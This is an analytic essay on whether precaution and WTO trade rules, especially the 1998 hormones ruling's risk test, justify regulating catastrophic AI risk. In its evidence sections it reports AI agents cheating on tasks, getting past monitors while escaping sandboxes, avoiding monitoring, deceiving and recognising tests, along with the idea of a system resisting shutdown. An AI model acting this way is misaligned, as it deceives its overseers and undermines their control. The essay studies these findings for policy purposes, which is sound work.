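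Waiting may also not produce the missing knowledge. Kolt observes that the AI industry puts far more effort into making systems capable than into their safety or social impact, and that large-scale harms, such as those to critical infrastructure, get far fewer resources than harms already documented. If Kolt is right, a government that intends to wait for better evidence should probably fund research to produce it.

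Citing the WTO would therefore add little to the critics' case, whose strength depends on whether the evidence is as thin as they think and on how they compare the losses on each side.

### Certain benefits and an uncertain catastrophe

Critics of precaution often rely on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle "threatens to be paralyzing". He reasoned that regulating and failing to regulate both carry risks, so a strict rule against risk forbids both. McGinnis cites the book in arguing that precaution ignores the benefits of the innovation it prevents.

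But Sunstein made an exception, as Druzin and colleagues point out. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, precaution is legitimate when people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which nobody can assign a probability. Regulators may then insist on a large margin of safety with less evidence that the harm is probable, though they should choose the least costly means. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the principle would justify regulating AI's existential risk now. At the least, it makes it harder for McGinnis to rely on Sunstein.

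The principle does not determine which imagined catastrophes deserve a margin of safety, and people can imagine one for most technologies. Precautions may also create their own risk of catastrophe, for example if delaying AI delayed a defence against a pandemic.

Supporters of precaution also disagree about what role costs should play. The Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known statement of the principle, refers to "cost-effective measures". Druzin and colleagues take this to mean the cheapest way of reaching a given level of safety, so that the benefits of AI affect the choice of method but not whether to act. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, takes it to mean measures whose benefits exceed their costs. On his reading, a large enough loss of innovation can justify rejecting a precaution.

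Kaivanto, an economist, argues that moderate versions of precaution and of the innovation principle are compatible, because both require a regulator to count the cost of two mistakes. One is to block a harmless technology and the other is to allow a harmful one. His model compares the expected costs, meaning the size of each loss weighted by its probability:

R = expected cost of wrongly blocking ÷ expected cost of wrongly allowing

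The regulator should intervene if R is small enough and let the technology through if R is large enough. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor, perhaps with a supervised trial of limited length and scale. The width of this middle range depends on how well scientists can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If they cannot tell them apart at all, the range disappears, and the regulator should block the technology when R is below 1 and allow it when R is above 1. Kaivanto adds that the same thing happens in practice when the public stops trusting the science. Each side then goes by its own view of the costs, and the debate polarises.

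Some invented numbers show how the weighing works. Suppose the chance that a system is catastrophic is 1 in 1,000, and that wrongly allowing it would be 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one:

R = (0.999 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 10,000) ≈ 0.1

With no science to separate safe systems from dangerous ones, the regulator should block the system, even though it is almost certainly harmless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 instead, R rises to about 100 and the regulator should allow it. McGinnis's contrast between certain benefits and a disputed risk does not settle whether to allow the system, and neither does the fact that extinction would be very bad, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody has.

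The model fails if one loss counts as infinite. If extinction is infinitely bad, R is zero whenever the probability of extinction is above zero, and the regulator would have to block any technology that cannot be proved harmless. Kaivanto sets aside versions of precaution that refuse all trade-offs in this way. He thinks Castro and McLaughlin make the opposite mistake, with an innovation principle so strong that no risk could outweigh the loss of innovation.

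The idea in paragraph 186 is more useful here than in the critics' argument. A regulator who first asks whether there is any evidence for a risk, and only then multiplies its probability by the size of the loss, will not have to act on every frightening story and will not dismiss a risk just because it is small. This approach borrows the Appellate Body's reasoning without treating it as law, but it does not help the regulator decide whether a risk's probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

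### Does precaution oblige states to regulate AI?

Many supporters of precaution make fairly modest proposals. Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, wants the EU to apply the precautionary principle more widely to AI and accepts that this might slow innovation. She suggests, for example, keeping deepfake technology, which fabricates realistic images of people, off platforms that children use. Nobody yet knows how much psychological harm it would do to them. The ruling excludes theoretical uncertainty, but that would be a poor objection to this proposal, because cyberbullying is a familiar harm and the doubt is mostly about its scale.

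Druzin and colleagues go much further. They start from the possibility that an AI system more intelligent than people will pursue a badly specified goal and resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving the goal. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. They concede that scientists have no consensus on the threat and that most experts who warn of it do not claim it is probable.

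They then argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and extends beyond the environment to health and dangerous technologies. To show that it can oblige states to act, they cite the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A chamber of the tribunal held in 2011 that states' duty of care applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

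The last part of the argument is about the human right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and has considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Druzin and colleagues infer that governments must supervise private AI developers, whom human rights law does not bind directly.

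Druzin and colleagues use the hormones ruling only to support their fallback position, that precaution may justify regulation even if it does not require it, and so may protect a state against trade claims. They quote the sentence in paragraph 194 that lets governments act in good faith on a divergent scientific opinion, and add the remark about irreversible harm from paragraph 124. Neither passage obliges a government to act, so the claim that states *must* regulate AI has to rest on the other authorities.

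Those authorities are less secure than the article's conclusion suggests. Druzin and colleagues disclose most of the problems, largely in footnotes. They cite paragraph 123, where the Appellate Body said that precaution, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". AI regulation falls mostly outside environmental law. They also cite the *EC–Biotech* panel, which observed in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The 2024 opinion does not fill this gap, because it concerned the marine environment.

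Their argument from the right to life is stronger, since that right applies whatever the legal status of precaution. But a threat must still be reasonably foreseeable, which requires evidence. The European Court of Human Rights has in some cases required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues consider this too narrow for dangers to society at large and point to the court's cases on hazardous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. Engineers understand those dangers quite well, however, so the cases are clearer about a state's duty to prevent known kinds of accident than about what it owes people when experts dispute whether a danger exists.

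Druzin and colleagues never mention paragraph 186, although it bears on some of their wording. They write that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero", and that nobody can prudently rule out an intelligence explosion, in which a system rapidly improves itself. On its own, that is the argument Europe lost with. Their account of why a system might resist being switched off is better, because it gives a reason to expect harm rather than only noting that nobody has proved safety. It resembles Dr Lucier's extrapolation from how hormones act on cells, which failed partly because specific studies suggested the opposite. They could also have cited the Appellate Body's refusal, in paragraph 186, to require a minimum level of risk. That is probably the most helpful passage in the ruling for people worried about an improbable extinction.

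Paragraph 186 poses the greatest difficulty for one of their bolder proposals. They suggest that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, and that developers should bear the burden of proof. They admit that this reversal of the burden lacks sufficient international support, and cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to infer it from a precautionary approach. The proposal also resembles the most extreme version of precaution in Kaivanto's classification, under which a ban lasts until science shows that the damage will not occur, or permanently if science can never show that.

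Druzin and colleagues also use paragraph 194 selectively. They stop before the sentence in which the Appellate Body says that a divergent opinion can support a measure "especially" where the risk is life-threatening and people perceive it as a "clear and imminent threat". "Especially" does not introduce a condition, and the Appellate Body referred to how people perceive the threat, so a government could still rely on a minority view about a distant danger. But to claim the extra support those words offer, it would have to show that people see the threat as clear and imminent. Human extinction is life-threatening, but Druzin and colleagues themselves describe the risk as unclear. On imminence, they report that many experts expect AI to match human abilities within a decade, though they also argue that a threat need not be imminent for the right to life to apply.

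Finally, they leave the content of the regulation to later work. This makes their fallback position hard to test, because the Appellate Body asked whether a particular measure had a rational relationship to a risk assessment. A duty to test models before release would need very different support from a worldwide ban on training them. Kaivanto likewise argues that nobody can estimate the cost of a mistaken intervention without knowing what the intervention is.

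## Whether the test reaches AI laws and how the evidence would fare

The 1998 test binds a government only when it adopts a sanitary or phytosanitary measure, and an AI safety law is almost never one. An annex to the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* defines these measures by the dangers they address: pests and diseases of animals and plants; harmful substances and organisms in food, drink or animal feed; diseases that people catch from animals, plants or products made from them; and other damage by pests. These dangers do not include a model helping someone attack a power grid or a model escaping its developer's control.

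AI laws aimed at biological weapons come closest to being covered by the SPS Agreement. A law that stops models from explaining how to make a dangerous virus protects people from disease, but a virus that spreads from person to person doesn't arrive in food or on an animal. A rule for AI systems that check meat for contaminants might qualify, because the annex includes testing and inspection procedures, but it would have little to do with the catastrophic risks that people worry about.

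### The WTO rules that could apply instead

Other product rules come under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as national security or human health or safety. How much restriction is necessary depends partly on the risks of not achieving the objective. Governments assessing these risks should consider, among other things, "available scientific and technical information" and the product's intended uses.

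This is a much looser duty than the one Europe broke. A government need not base the regulation on a risk assessment, and scientific information is only one of the things it should consider. An exporter would do better to argue that a milder rule would work as well than to argue that the risk cannot be ascertained. A panel might still ask whether there is any risk at all, since it is hard to call a rule necessary if the danger is imaginary. The panel could consult the hormones ruling on that question, but Article 2.2 does not require it to.

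It is also unclear whether AI laws are technical regulations. Under earlier rulings, a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, specify its characteristics and be mandatory. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, points out that much of the EU AI Act concerns matters such as privacy and human rights, which may have little to do with a system's technical characteristics. But a panel in a dispute over Malaysian palm oil accepted that a biofuel's eligibility to count as renewable was a product characteristic. Being safe enough for the European market might be one too, though Azevedo leaves the question open. A law requiring a company to publish its safety plans is further from the definition, because it regulates what the developer does rather than the model's features.

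The TBT Agreement also covers only goods. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) would treat AI inside a robot or a car as part of a good, and AI that provides information on its own as a service. Some products could be either, such as car navigation, which can come as a phone app or in a separate device. Customers mostly reach the leading models over the internet, so the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) probably matters more for catastrophic risk.

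GATS has no equivalent of Article 5.1. Its ban on limiting the number of suppliers applies only in sectors that a member has agreed to open, and even there a member can invoke general exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order or human life. To decide whether a measure is "necessary", a tribunal weighs the importance of the interest, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, then asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The exceptions, set out in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, do not cover arbitrary discrimination or disguised restrictions on trade.

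Sekine thinks necessity would be the EU's biggest hurdle, because the AI Act can keep a system off the market, but concludes that the act can be consistent with WTO rules. Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) examined the act's prohibitions and found that they could conflict with both the GATS and the TBT Agreement.

The GATS security exception is of limited use to regulators. One part covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel interpreted this as armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability, and said that ordinary political or economic differences were not enough. Sekine therefore doubts that this part would cover the AI Act in peacetime, though a later panel took a somewhat wider view of what counts as an emergency. Other parts cover supplies to the military and duties under the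 UN Charter. Under the TBT Agreement, a government can pursue national security even without an emergency, as long as the regulation restricts trade no more than necessary.

### The EU AI Act in the TBT Committee

In November 2021, the EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee, where WTO members discuss one another's product rules. It filed the draft under information technology, while Kenya filed a code of practice for AI under electrical machinery. Notifying a law does not settle whether the TBT Agreement covers it, and Azevedo notes that nobody criticises a member for notifying too much.

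In March 2022 China raised concerns that the definition of an AI system was too broad. It also wanted the EU to drop a requirement that developers give market authorities access to source code. The EU replied that the definition had to be wide enough to cover future technology, and that authorities would need to give reasons before asking for the code. From November 2022 China also questioned the procedures for checking compliance and the size of the fines.

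In Azevedo's account, no member objected that the risks were speculative. But Azevedo found the committee's discussions superficial, and members settle many concerns bilaterally without publishing the outcome. The 2021 draft also gave members little reason to debate catastrophe because, according to Sekine, EU legislators added the rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" only during their final negotiations.

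### What the 1998 test would make of the evidence

No WTO agreement, then, requires a government to show that a catastrophic AI risk is ascertainable before legislating. The discussion below uses the test only as an analogy, which is still useful because the test separates claims that people tend to conflate when they argue about AI.

Nobody can prove that AI will never cause a catastrophe, but that theoretical uncertainty alone would not satisfy the test for AI laws, just as it did not for the ban on hormone-treated beef.

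An expert's estimate of the probability is better evidence, but its weight depends on the reasoning behind it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, while judging current models low-risk. Hubinger works on the problem directly, unlike Dr Lucier, who had not studied hormone residues in meat. But a personal estimate does not show how its author got from the evidence to the number, a step that Australia's experts also failed to explain in the apples case.

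*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent that a failure to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Even a survey this large is therefore poor evidence of the size of the danger, though it is decent evidence that many qualified people see one.

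Much more evidence supports the claim that tested models behave in ways that could lead to serious harm. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan tested the actual products, whereas the cancer agency in the hormones case had not examined residues in meat.

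The results are specific to cheating, though, so they would support a law requiring developers to measure and disclose it, but not a ban on training larger models to prevent extinction. Supporters of such a ban would still have to explain how an agent that cheats on a task becomes one that kills people. Since the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, a single assessment of AI as a whole would hide most of what a regulator needs to know.

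Even the lowest rate could matter in heavy use. If ordinary tasks resembled Gray Swan's scenarios and each run were independent, the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat at least once in 100 runs would be:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55 per cent

This is the same kind of calculation as the one behind the Appellate Body's figure of 371 cancers, and it has a similar weakness. The real figure could be far lower if the scenarios lead agents to cheat more often than ordinary work does.

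The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) provides evidence closer to loss of control. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are supposed to confine a program, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows what they can do but provides little evidence of what they would do unprompted. It is somewhat similar to Dr Liehr's evidence that oestradiol damages DNA at high doses, since both show a real mechanism under conditions that may not match ordinary use.

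Weak supervision also counts as a source of risk, just as misuse of the hormones did. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Two researchers with deep access found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which train models by reward. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Europe needed this kind of study of actual control problems in 1998.

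OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder for a regulator to use. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These findings concern a particular model and come from people who had full access to it. But the news reports give OpenAI's conclusion without the test results, so an outside government could not check the reasoning. Europe faced a similar problem with the confidential material on MGA.

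Governments could also rely on an international assessment, as the Appellate Body allowed. The nearest equivalent of JECFA's work is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. These findings support testing and preparation more than they support a ban. However, the report dates from February, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so a model may do well on a safety test only because it recognised the test.

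The evidence is much simpler for harms that have already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. As with asbestos, the existence of the danger is no longer in dispute. The attack is good evidence for rules against AI-assisted hacking but provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

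### Assessing harms that nobody can list

Australia's experts could list the steps by which a pest might arrive with an apple, but nobody can do the same for everything a general-purpose model might do. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a chapter on AI and trade rules, explains that testers can check whether a system gives stable and repeatable results for given inputs, but cannot definitively assess a system that will draw inferences from new information. Validation also normally depends on experts who know more than the system, which becomes a problem once the system outperforms them.

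An assessor can start from the model instead of the list of outcomes, testing what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the developer's controls would stop it from causing harm. The assessor may describe the results in words and state what remains uncertain. The Appellate Body accepted qualitative assessments, so an assessment would not fail just because it lacked a reliable probability. Where even a qualitative assessment is impossible, the closest analogy is a provisional measure under Article 5.7.

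This method still misses dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The 1998 test does not help with these dangers, because they are hard to distinguish from theoretical uncertainty.

### Risk thresholds in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

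New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk. Its definition, which Sekine quotes, covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. The act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

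In both the Californian and European definitions, "foreseeable" sets roughly the same requirement as "ascertainable", since a government needs some reason to expect a harm before it can call the harm foreseeable. California's figures set a minimum size for the harm, so even a near certainty of 40 deaths would not count. They set no minimum probability, although a court might read one into "material", so a small chance of a very large disaster could count, which fits paragraph 186.

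The computing thresholds are cruder because a model can cross one before anyone has seen it do anything dangerous. A ban based on computing power alone would therefore resemble Europe's case against MGA, which relied on the hormone's similarity to other hormones. A duty to test needs less evidence, because its purpose is to find out whether the danger exists.

The three laws mostly impose duties of this kind. Under the EU rules, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. In California and New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A government that starts with these duties may have the studies by the time it has to defend a ban, as Europe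 did not in 1998.

The quality of that evidence will depend on who produces it and how much they release. Developers run many of the tests themselves, and outside evaluators accept conditions on what they publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its embedded assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication, while Anthropic can require METR to make narrow redactions. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year.
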